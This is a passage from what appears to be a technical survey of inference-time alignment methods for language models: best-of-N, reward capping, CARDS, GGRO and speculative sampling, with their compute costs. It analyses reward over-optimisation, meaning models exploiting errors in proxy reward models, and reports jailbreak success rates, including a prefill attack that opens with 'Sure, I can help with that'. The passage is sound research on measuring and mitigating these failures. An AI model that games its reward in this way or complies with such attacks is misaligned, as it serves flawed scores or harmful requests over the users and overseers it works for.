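| 2 | 0.7% | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 3.74 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks at a β of about 1.05. At a β of 0.5, it is less than half the unsteered model's.

Best-of-N does better in this example because it ignores the size of the error and can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N. Best-of-16 returns a flawed response 1.6 percent of the time and has an average true reward of 1.78. But with 1,000 draws, best-of-N returns a flawed response 63 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.74.

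### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised responses against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, and its relationship to the proxy score was similar for both methods.

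For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

The gold reward is measured relative to the base model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). The gain is therefore gone when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

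*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, so a developer can't calculate a safe strength from the size of a dataset. The gold model also only stands in for people. The experiment therefore shows how two models' scores diverge, which may differ from how a model loses human approval.

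### Finding the best strength

Khalaf and colleagues try to locate the peak for methods that draw several responses and choose one. Their main theorem is that, for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses, the average true reward changes direction at most once as the strength increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem allows cases in which it never happens.

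The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of measured reward and for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of best-of-N then rises to 0.61 with 3 draws, falls to 0.05 with 45 and rises to 0.63 with 1,000. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the measured reward rises, which may often be roughly the case.

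Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point using a sample of responses with both measured and true rewards. One method it tunes is soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's measured reward. At the turning point, the chosen responses' true rewards have zero covariance with their measured rewards, after the measured rewards are converted to percentiles. Stronger steering helps while the covariance is positive, because higher-scoring responses still tend to be better, and does harm once it is negative.

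The true rewards can come from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to use on every request, because HedgeTune needs them only once. But HedgeTune chooses one strength to suit the calibration prompts as a whole, and that strength may be too high for a prompt on which the reward model is unusually inaccurate.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They made the measured reward correct except at the top of its range, where a higher score meant a worse response. Even when this error affected only the top 5 percent, tuned soft best-of-N with about 50 or more draws achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N with the same number of draws.

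Another experiment used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on the preferences of a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning the steering strength avoided the decline. Some of the small reward models were so poor that the best strength was zero, which means no steering at all.

### Pessimistic sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025, a different team from DeAL's) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that every algorithm relying on an imperfect reward model has cases in which its true reward falls short of the desired distribution's by at least ¼ · ε · √C. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's responses. C measures coverage as the ratio of a response's probability under the desired distribution to its probability under the base model, averaged over the desired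 distribution. It is larger when the base model is less likely to write the desired responses.

For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most about

R_max · C/N + ε · √N

ignoring constants and logarithms, where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as probable, which can make the average squared error N times as large. Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For an ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, before constants.

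Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential with a straight line:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

The number λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution is optimal when the penalty is the χ² divergence, which depends on the squared ratio between the two distributions. The χ² divergence therefore penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than KL divergence does. The algorithm estimates λ from N draws and then uses rejection sampling. The number of draws it needs grows roughly in proportion to R_max/β, whereas rejection sampling from π\* can need exp(R_max/β).

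With the right β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and extra draws never push it below that guarantee. Huang and colleagues add that π\* can fail to achieve it at any β.

In the example with flawed responses, the straight line with a β of 0.1 gives 96 percent good responses and 4 percent flawed ones. Its average true reward is 1.92, versus at most 1.18 for the exponential. Best-of-N reaches 1.91 with 38 draws, so the pessimistic method's main advantage over it here is that extra draws don't make its results worse.

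The experiments show a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, the base model, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both methods could use up to 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −0.7 ± 4.8 | −5.6 ± 5.5 |
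| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 7.6 ± 6.1 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 25.4 ± 6.1 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 21.1 ± 5.6 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |

The pessimistic method helps most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made the base model worse. Many of the other differences are within the error ranges. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but didn't choose the best N for best-of-N. They suggest that best-of-N does well here because answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

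### Capping the reward

Token-level steering can over-optimise too. Wang and colleagues ran greedy ARGS on Qwen3-8B with HH-RLHF prompts at strengths (1/β) of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. At each strength, GPT-4 compared 300 responses with unsteered ones. They found no sign of over-optimisation at 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward rose, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell below 40 percent.

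They then capped the reward for each token, so any score above the cap was treated as equal to the cap. Caps of 2 and 5 both lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's evaluation at the higher strengths. With the cap of 2, they saw no over-optimisation.

To explain this, they prove that if every prefix score lies between 0 and B, a response of at most T tokens satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ T · B/β

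Steering multiplies each token's probability by at most exp(B/β), so over T tokens the limit is exp(TB/β). This bound is very loose. With a B of 2, a strength of 1.5 and 128 tokens, it allows 384 nats, but over-optimisation can begin at a few nats. The proof also requires a lower limit on the scores, which a cap alone doesn't provide. The experiment is therefore better evidence for caps than the theorem is.

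In the example with flawed responses, a cap of 2 gives the flawed responses the same score as the good ones. At a β of 0.5, this raises the average true reward from 0.51 to 1.44. But a cap discards all score differences above it, including the correct ones, and a cap of 1 would give every response the same score and remove the steering. On a dataset of Reddit questions, controlled decoding raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 2.95 to 3.10, and a cap reduced it to 2.96. With ARGS, a cap changed the average only slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29.

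Wang and colleagues therefore reshape the reward within the cap. They prove that, among rewards between 0 and B, the best one for the user gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold depends on the prompt and equals the average reward that the steered model achieves. In practice they use a smooth S-shaped curve, because a sharp threshold can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in reward.

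In the Reddit test, this raised the average reward to 3.37 for controlled decoding and 3.40 for ARGS. Across the tests, GPT-4 rated the reshaped version at least as good as the original in about 67 percent of comparisons. But the proof assumes the original reward is the user's true preference, so only the cap protects against errors in that reward.

### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

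*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, by Lin and Zhang, limits where steering happens. The method, GGRO, works on one segment at a time:

1. The base model writes greedily until the entropy of its next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold, which marks the end of the segment.
2. The reward model's gradient indicates which token at the start of the segment would raise the score most. GGRO inserts this "nudging token", and the base model writes the segment again.
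3. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The attacks are harmful requests followed by the opening "Sure, I can help with that", which the model has to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
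|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 8.41 | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

The gain against attacks is substantial, although GGRO refused more harmless requests than best-of-64 did. The two were about equal in helpfulness, with GGRO winning 45.3 percent of direct comparisons judged by Gemini and best-of-64 winning 44.7 percent. The reasoning tests had only 100 and 210 questions, so GGRO's lead over best-of-64 amounts to a few answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 67.8 to 59.4 percent, and CARDS reduced it to 60.5 percent.

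The gradient seems to matter mainly for safety. When Lin and Zhang replaced the nudging tokens with ordinary samples from the base model, the attack success rate rose from 26 to 38 percent, but accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points. About one token in ten was a nudging token at the threshold used against attacks.

Lin and Zhang tested for over-optimisation by giving GGRO and best-of-N more computation on MMLU-Pro. As N rose from 2 to 48, best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as it went from one to eight versions per segment, and its reward levelled off. Lin and Zhang attribute GGRO's result to its small number of candidates, which makes it less likely to choose one with an extreme scoring error. That is plausible, but the test doesn't cover more than eight versions.

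Gradients can also lead to text that wrongly earns a high reward and that the base model would rarely write. SEA, an earlier method that uses reward gradients to change the probabilities of all the tokens, scored 7.34 for helpfulness, below the unsteered model. GGRO probably avoids much of this damage because the base model writes everything except the nudging tokens.

### Scoring text with the reward that steered it

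Many papers on steered decoding evaluate responses with the same reward model that guided them. Khanov and colleagues did this for ARGS, as did Wang and colleagues in their main results. This is a reasonable way to test whether a decoder raises its reward, but it can't detect over-optimisation, because a response with an overestimated reward counts as a success. Lin and Zhang similarly say that GGRO finds more high-quality candidates than sampling, but they measure quality with the reward model whose gradients produced those candidates.

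Scoring with a second reward model is a better test. When Wang and colleagues did this, reshaping still improved on plain ARGS, by 0.20 points with one pair of reward models and 0.06 with another. When the two models in the second pair ranked ten responses to the same prompt, they ordered 40 percent of the response pairs differently and had the same top response only 20 percent of the time. A small gain under a second model can therefore come from differences in how the two models score responses, as well as from over-optimisation. A large gain isn't conclusive either, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

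Language-model judges such as GPT-4 don't depend on the steering reward, but they can also miss flaws, as ChatGPT's ratings of unfaithful summaries showed. Tasks with verifiable answers avoid this problem, so the falls in accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro are some of the clearest evidence of over-optimisation. Accuracy on these tasks reveals little about qualities such as tact or usefulness, for which human ratings remain the most direct evidence.

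### Over-optimisation in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the same faulty reward has the same problem, as Gao and colleagues showed for reinforcement learning. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, judging quality by GPT-4's preferences. Win rates followed the same kind of curve as in Gao and colleagues' work, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for response length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

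A developer can respond to reward-model errors more easily with a steered decoder than with a fine-tuned model. A fine-tuned model has the errors in its weights, so the developer must retrain it or return to an earlier version. With a steered decoder, the developer can lower the steering strength, reduce N or replace the reward model before the next request. The developer can also use weaker steering for topics on which the reward model is unreliable.

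This flexibility helps only if someone notices the problem. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the N at which over-optimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt. A decoder also searches for a high score anew for each prompt, so it can exploit errors in the reward that are specific to that prompt and that tests on other prompts would miss.

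## The cost in model calls and waiting time

A steered decoder searches for a good response on every request, so every request takes extra computation. The easiest way to compare methods is to count model calls. The table gives the totals for a response of T tokens. The last column assumes T = 128, with 20 draws for best-of-N, 40 candidates for token-level steering, and 10 candidates with 32 tokens each for lookahead.

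| Method | Language-model calls | Reward-model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | T | 0 | 128 |
| Best-of-N | N · T | N | 2,580 |
| Token-level steering, one call per candidate | T | k · T | 5,248 |
| Token-level steering, one call for the whole vocabulary | T | T | 256 |
| Lookahead of L tokens for each candidate | T + k · L · T | k · T | 42,368 |

These counts treat all calls alike, but a call to a small reward model takes less compute than a call to a large language model. A reward model can also process a finished response in a single call, while the language model needs T sequential calls to generate it.

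### Computation, waiting time and throughput

Total computation is the work that all the calls require. Waiting time depends mainly on how many calls must run one after another. Throughput is the amount of text a server produces per second for all its users. Best-of-20 needs 20 times the computation of plain decoding, but its draws are independent, so a server with spare capacity can generate them at the same time.

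Writing several responses together takes little more time than writing one, because a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce a token but does little arithmetic with them. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. Its weights take up 14 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds, during which the arithmetic units are mostly idle. With batching, the GPU reads the weights once to produce a token for every response in the batch.

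In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on one H100 GPU. Responses had at most 256 tokens, and the costs are based on a price of $4 per GPU-hour.

| Responses at once | Latency | Tokens per second | GPU cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 s | 140 | $7.96 |
| 8 | 1.92 s | 947 | $1.17 |
| 32 | 2.13 s | 3,377 | $0.33 |
| 128 | 2.82 s | 10,230 | $0.11 |

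A batch of 32 took only 16 percent longer than a single response, so best-of-32 would add little waiting time on an otherwise idle GPU. On a busy server, the extra draws take places that other users' requests could have filled, so the operator pays for each of them. When Verma let the software add and remove requests continuously, the cost fell to $0.063 per million tokens. At that price, best-of-20 costs about $1.26 per million tokens delivered, 20 times the price of plain decoding on the same server but less than a sixth of the price of plain decoding one request at a time.

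*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why larger batches still take longer. The server may not have room for all N responses at once, the batch finishes only when its longest response does, and each additional response slightly slows every step.

A load test by Verma suggests that the slowdown can be small. Raising the load on a Qwen3-8B server from 4 to 64 requests per second, as best-of-16 would do, increased the median wait for the first token from 67 to 84 milliseconds. The server was probably keeping up at the higher load, even though it completed only 31 requests per second. Each run had just 200 requests and, at every load, ended about 3 seconds after the last request arrived, which is roughly how long the last responses needed to finish.

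Memory sets a firmer limit. The server stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. With Qwen3-14B on one H100, Verma found room for 245,088 tokens, or 119 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If every user gets best-of-16, the cache can serve only 7 users at once, or somewhat more if the draws share the stored prompt.

A server with high total throughput can still be slow for each user. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) reports a total of 109 tokens per second with ten requests running at once, while each request received 11 to 15. At that speed, a 256-token answer takes about 17 to 23 seconds, and a method that doubles the number of sequential steps doubles that time.

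Serving software also has a large effect on speed. In another test with Qwen3-8B, Verma got 24 tokens per second from the standard Hugging Face library with one request at a time, 654 with batches of 32, and 13,393 from vLLM, an engine built for serving many users. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gain with LLaMA-2-13B on an A100, where switching from a Hugging Face pipeline to vLLM raised throughput from 2.8 to 14.1 requests per second and cut median latency from 1,420 to 310 milliseconds. Both results are for plain generation. A token-level decoder may gain less, because it has to call a second model before choosing each token.

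### Drawing a second batch only when it is worth the wait

Best-of-N can save computation by stopping once it has a good response. Drawing one response at a time saves the most computation but gives up the speed of parallel draws. Jacobson and colleagues argue that doubling the waiting time to halve the computation is rarely worthwhile on a server that can run draws in parallel.

Their compromise is to draw at most two batches. After the first, the system estimates the percentile u of the best response among everything the model might write for that prompt. A second batch of N responses then raises the expected percentile by

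gain = (1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N + 1)

Four more draws raise the best response so far by an average of 6.6 percentage points if it is at the 80th percentile, but by only 0.5 points if it is at the 95th. The system draws the second batch only if this gain exceeds a penalty for the extra responses and the expected wait. It predicts the wait from the time the first batch took, so it needs no direct information about the server's load.

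In simulations, Jacobson and colleagues matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N while lowering a combined measure of responses generated and waiting time. Using the measured wait helped most when waiting times varied widely and the first batch's time predicted the second's well. They assumed that few of the server's other users follow the same policy. If most did, their decisions would change the server load they were reacting to.

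### Reward-model size and caching

Rashid and colleagues estimate the cost of PARGS, their token-level method, in arithmetic operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, leaving aside the parameters that represent the vocabulary. With k candidates at each step, the extra cost relative to plain decoding is

overhead = k · (reward-model parameters / language-model parameters)

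Their DeBERTa reward model has about 0.3 billion such parameters, and GPT2-large has about 0.7 billion. With 10 candidates, steering GPT2-large adds 4.3 times the computation of plain decoding. Steering Llama-2-7B with the same reward model adds only 0.47 times. Best-of-10 adds 9 times with either model, because it writes nine additional responses. Token-level steering therefore seems to add the least computation, relative to plain decoding, when a small reward model steers a large language model, although the scores may be worse.

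The estimate assumes that the reward model processes only the newest token in each call. Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) explains that this works if the reward model reads only from left to right, because a new token then leaves the stored results for earlier tokens unchanged. DeBERTa reads in both directions, so it has to process the whole text again for every candidate. For a 128-token response with 10 candidates per step, that means processing 82,560 tokens instead of 1,280, even without the prompt. By this count, the reward model adds about 30 times the computation of plain decoding with Llama-2-7B, which is more than best-of-10 adds. The waiting time grows less than the computation because the reward model can process the tokens of each text in parallel.

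Scoring the whole vocabulary in one call removes the factor of k. GenARM does this, and so does FaRMA, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues present in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). On TL;DR summaries, FaRMA took 2.99 seconds per response, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier token-level steering.

FaRMA also scores a prefix by its best possible completion, which matches the exact value function only in the limit of very strong steering. For example, FaRMA scores a prefix that leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability higher than one that always leads to 4. At a β of 10, the exact value function gives the first prefix 1.19 and the second 1.49. The gain in speed comes from the design of the reward model, so a scorer trained for a different target could also be faster.

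### How CARDS works

CARDS, by Li and colleagues, reduces the number of reward-model calls by scoring segments, and reduces wasted text by discarding only the segments that score badly. It repeats these steps until the response is complete:

1. The base model writes until the entropy of its next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. This usually happens at the start of a new idea, so the segment ends just before that point. No segment is longer than about 32 tokens.
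2. The reward model scores the response so far, including the new segment.
3. If the score reaches a target, CARDS keeps the segment. If it falls short, CARDS keeps the segment with probability exp((score − target)/β).
4. If CARDS rejects the segment, the base model writes another from the same point.

With β set to 0.7, a segment that scores 1 point below the target has a 24 percent chance of acceptance, and one that scores 2 points below has a 6 percent chance. The target rises steadily over the response because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

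Redrawing segments instead of whole responses can save a lot of work. Suppose a response has eight segments and each draw of a segment is acceptable half the time. Drawing whole responses until all eight segments are acceptable takes 256 attempts on average. Drawing one segment at a time takes an average of 16 segment draws, or about as much text as two responses. The saving depends on ordinary reward models scoring complete segments accurately, which Li and colleagues report that they do. CARDS only approximates π\*, because it uses the score of an unfinished response in place of the exact value and treats all scores above the target alike.

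### Speed and quality of CARDS

The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF, with responses of up to 128 tokens. GPT-4 rated these responses from 1 to 10. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and the last column gives the share that succeeded.

| Method | Calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 rating | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not reported | not reported | 5.26 | 1.00 |
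| PPO | not reported | not reported | 5.76 | 0.95 |
| DPO | not reported | not reported | 5.52 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-20 | 2,580 | 234.7 | 5.80 | 0.95 |
| Whole-response rejection sampling | 2,574 | 224.3 | 5.79 | 0.95 |
| RAD/ARGS | 5,248 | 238.7 | 5.82 | 0.96 |
| TreeBoN | 902 | 96.2 | 6.05 | 0.95 |
| CARDS | 873 | 75.8 | 6.28 | 0.93 |

CARDS took 68 percent less time than best-of-20 and got the highest rating. TreeBoN, by Qiu and colleagues, combines best-of-N with a tree search over segments of fixed length. CARDS was 21 percent faster than TreeBoN here and 24 percent faster with Mistral-7B, although developers of a competing method produced these TreeBoN figures.

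The missing times for plain decoding matter most to a developer deciding whether to steer at all. Best-of-20 generated 2,000 responses in 234.7 minutes, so plain decoding would probably have taken about 12 minutes per 100 responses. CARDS therefore takes about six and a half times as long as plain decoding.

Judging by the same figures, best-of-20 appears to have generated its responses one after another, at about 7 seconds each. Generating them in parallel on a GPU with enough memory would greatly reduce the wait. If the slowdown were as small as Verma's 16 percent for a batch of 32, best-of-20 would take about 8 seconds per prompt, compared with 45 for CARDS. CARDS would still need less computation, but users would wait longer for it on a lightly loaded server.

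Batching is harder for CARDS because responses reach the ends of their segments at different times. Li and colleagues tried ending all segments in a batch together, based on the average entropy. With Mistral-7B, the average reward fell from 12.17 for single responses to 9.74 for batches of four, and GPT-4's rating fell from 7.66 to 7.48. They expect batching to work better with software that can change the batch at every step.

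The safety gain in the table is small. The steered LLaMA model still complied with 93 percent of the harmful requests. Mistral-7B was safer to begin with, and CARDS lowered its compliance rate from 71 to 63 percent.

Some of the measured reward also comes from scoring responses with the same reward model that steered them. By that model's scores, CARDS raised Mistral's average from 5.05 to 12.49. When Li and colleagues used the LLaMA reward model to score the responses instead, CARDS reached 6.14 and the unsteered model 6.05. GPT-4's rating did rise, from 7.05 to 7.65, so the responses probably improved, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

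Stronger steering takes more model calls. In a separate test with LLaMA, lowering β from 0.7 to 0.1 increased the calls per response from 779 to 1,872, while the average reward fell from 8.71 to 7.85. Raising the final target from 8 to 9 at a β of 0.7 took 50 percent more calls and increased the reward by only 0.4. The entropy rule mainly improves speed. With Mistral, responses were rated slightly better when segments ended at full stops than when they followed the entropy rule, but they took 55 percent more language-model calls.

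A smaller reward model also saves time but lowers quality. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, ARGS took 134 minutes per 100 responses instead of 239, but GPT-4's rating of its responses fell from 5.82 to 3.49. The rating for CARDS fell less, from 6.28 to 5.48, which suggests that scoring at better points in the text makes a weak reward model more useful.

### Why lookahead is slow

DeAL looks ahead up to 32 tokens for every candidate at each step, so a 20-token sentence with 10 candidates can take 6,400 language-model calls for the lookahead alone, compared with 20 for plain decoding. The system can continue the 10 candidates in parallel, but the 32 steps of each continuation must run in order, so the user waits more than 30 times as long even with perfect batching. Huang and colleagues leave faster versions to future work, but suggest that a model that needs less compute could write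 the continuations while the main model proposes the candidates.

Reward guidance can also be slow in diffusion language models. According to *FastGuide* (2026), ordinary guidance took 3.5–4.4 times as long as best-of-N and improved the reward by 0.6–1.0 points. Reusing earlier guidance calculations cut the time to 0.9–1.3 times that of best-of-N, but reduced the improvement to 0.1–0.65 points.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

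Prompting takes less computation than other ways of changing a model's behaviour. A 100-token safety prompt adds 100 tokens to the input, but the GPU processes them in parallel, and a server can store the results and reuse them for later requests. The prompt adds no sequential steps to generating the response. When a prompt works well enough, the extra computation for steering is hard to justify, though DeAL resisted simple attacks that defeated a safety prompt.

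Switching to a larger model is another option. In Verma's test on school mathematics, Qwen3-14B cost 30 percent more per correct answer than Qwen3-8B and raised accuracy from 92.0 to 94.7 percent. Best-of-2 with the smaller model would have roughly doubled the cost of each response. The larger model is a good choice when the goal is accuracy, but it doesn't help an organisation that needs a particular tone or policy.

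Fine-tuning has a one-off cost, after which each response takes the usual T calls. It becomes cheaper than steering after

n = (F − R) / d

responses, where F is the cost of fine-tuning, R is the cost of training a reward model that only the steered decoder needs, and d is the extra decoding cost per response. If a suitable reward model already exists, R is zero.

The CARDS timings give a d of about 38 seconds of GPU time, so the time saved over about 94 responses makes up for each GPU-hour of fine-tuning. Best-of-10 on a well-used server is far cheaper. At Verma's lowest price, nine extra responses of 256 tokens cost $0.000145, so a $4 GPU-hour of fine-tuning pays for itself only after about 27,600 responses.

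The size of F depends on the training run. PARGS was compared with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF data. That data contained about 146,000 pairs of texts with at most 512 tokens per text, or up to 150 million tokens in total. Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of reading it, and DPO also runs a frozen copy of the model, which raises the total to about four times. *Human-Less LLM Serving* puts the arithmetic limit of a GPU on the order of 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the run would take about 17 GPU-hours.

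| Steering method | Break-even if a reward model exists | Break-even if the developer must train one of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| CARDS, as timed | about 1,600 responses | about 400 responses |
| Best-of-10 on a well-used server | about 460,000 responses | about 115,000 responses |

The last column is lower because training a reward model of the same size takes about three quarters of the arithmetic of DPO. These figures are rough because they combine measurements from different GPUs. Real training runs also fall well short of the arithmetic limit, so F could be several times higher. The figures leave out failed runs and the work of testing each new model. Still, the difference between the rows shows that efficient serving can matter more than the choice between steering and fine-tuning.

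The calculation applies to one objective and one base model. A service with 50 clients who each want a different policy may incur F 50 times, and again whenever a policy changes. If a client sends only a few hundred requests before its policy changes, the total can be lower with steering. A popular assistant with one stable policy will quickly pass any of these break-even points.

### Combining training with steering

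Training and steering can also work together. If a base model follows a rule in 1 percent of its responses, rejection sampling needs 100 draws on average to get one that does. If fine-tuning raises the rate to 50 percent, sampling needs only two. Combining DeAL with RLHF made more responses harmless than either method alone without reducing helpfulness, but each response still required the full lookahead.

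Another combination does the sampling and scoring of best-of-N during training instead of at every request. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) describes BoNBoN, which draws several responses to each training prompt and teaches the model to imitate the best one and to prefer it to the worst. The trained model then writes only one response per request and needs no reward model.

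In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead train the model for the decoding method it will be used with. Ordinary RLHF improves the average quality of a single response. But if the finished system samples four responses and keeps the best (best-of-4), making good responses more likely can improve the result even if some of the others get worse. They prove that RLHF with a suitably transformed reward can find the best model for such a system.

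For each training prompt, the practical method draws 100 responses from the base model and converts the reward into a percentile u among them. It then runs PPO with a function of u, such as exp(10u), as the reward. With this function, an improvement from the 90th percentile to the 100th adds about 150 times as much reward as one from the 40th to the 50th.

The same idea applies when an attacker tries a harmful request N times and needs only one success. The worst of the N responses then matters most, so the function gives extra weight to improvements near the bottom of the range.

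In tests with PaLM-2 S, a model from Google, a larger model acted as the judge. With best-of-4, InfAlign's win rate over the base model was up to 3 percent higher than that of the best other training method on helpfulness, and up to 8 percent higher on summaries. When the worst of four responses counted, its win rate on harmlessness was up to 5 percent higher. The functions designed for best-of-2 and best-of-4 also beat the other methods at best-of-32, so a developer doesn't have to choose N before training.

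InfAlign adds 100 responses per training prompt to the one-off computation. With that many, Balashankar and colleagues' error bound puts a prompt's estimated percentiles within 14 percentage points of the true ones, with 95 percent confidence. The finished model still draws N responses per request, so the method saves money only if the better model allows a smaller N.

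## Faster steering with small draft models and fewer interventions

A steered decoder can save time by leaving most of the writing to a small model, or by scoring fewer candidates and positions. In ordinary decoding, speculative sampling uses a small model to speed up generation while still sampling exactly from the large model's distribution. Sampling exactly from a reward-shifted distribution is harder.

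### Speculative sampling

Leviathan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both described speculative sampling in 2023. It pairs the large model with a small draft model that uses the same vocabulary:

1. The draft model writes K tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all K tokens in a single call, which gives its own probability for each.
3. The decoder goes through the tokens from left to right and accepts each one with probability min(1, π_ref/p), where p is the draft model's probability for the token and π_ref is the large model's.
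4. At the first rejection, the decoder discards the remaining tokens and draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, π_ref − p). If it accepts all K tokens, it draws one more from the large model.

Each call to the large model therefore yields between 1 and K + 1 tokens.

In the two-token example, the large model starts with "a" 80 percent of the time and "b" 20 percent. Suppose a draft model gives each 50 percent. The decoder always accepts "a" and accepts "b" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It therefore rejects a "b" in 30 percent of all cases and replaces it with "a". The final probabilities are 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for "a" and 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2 for "b", the same as in the large model.

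The same calculation works for any vocabulary. Accepted drafts contribute min(p, π_ref) to a token's probability. The probability of a rejection is the sum of max(0, π_ref − p) over all tokens. A replacement token is drawn with probability max(0, π_ref − p) divided by that same sum, so the sum cancels and replacements contribute max(0, π_ref − p). The two contributions add up to π_ref. The cancellation requires both p and π_ref to sum to one.

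### When drafting saves time

Speculative sampling uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while the GPU reads the large model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the gain at 3 to 4 tokens per step for a single request. With 128 requests at once, the GPU has little idle capacity, and drafting can lower throughput. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speedup of almost 5 times over plain decoding for a variant that can use extra GPUs for drafting. Its gains are also largest with small batches.

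Published speedups for speculative decoding may be too optimistic for a busy service. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) points out that most evaluations handle one request at a time or use synchronised batches. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several variants in vLLM and found that the large model's checking took most of the running time and that measured speedups were well below the theoretical limits. Best-of-N uses the same idle capacity as speculative decoding, so a server can't get the full benefit of both.

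### Aligning only the draft model

In ordinary speculative sampling, an aligned draft model doesn't steer the output, which still follows the distribution of the unaligned large model. It also slows decoding, because fewer of the draft model's tokens are accepted. When Li and colleagues aligned a draft model with 125 million parameters, the acceptance rate with OPT-6.7B as the large model fell from 33 to 8 percent. With a 350-million-parameter draft model for OPT-13B, it fell from 42 to 13 percent.

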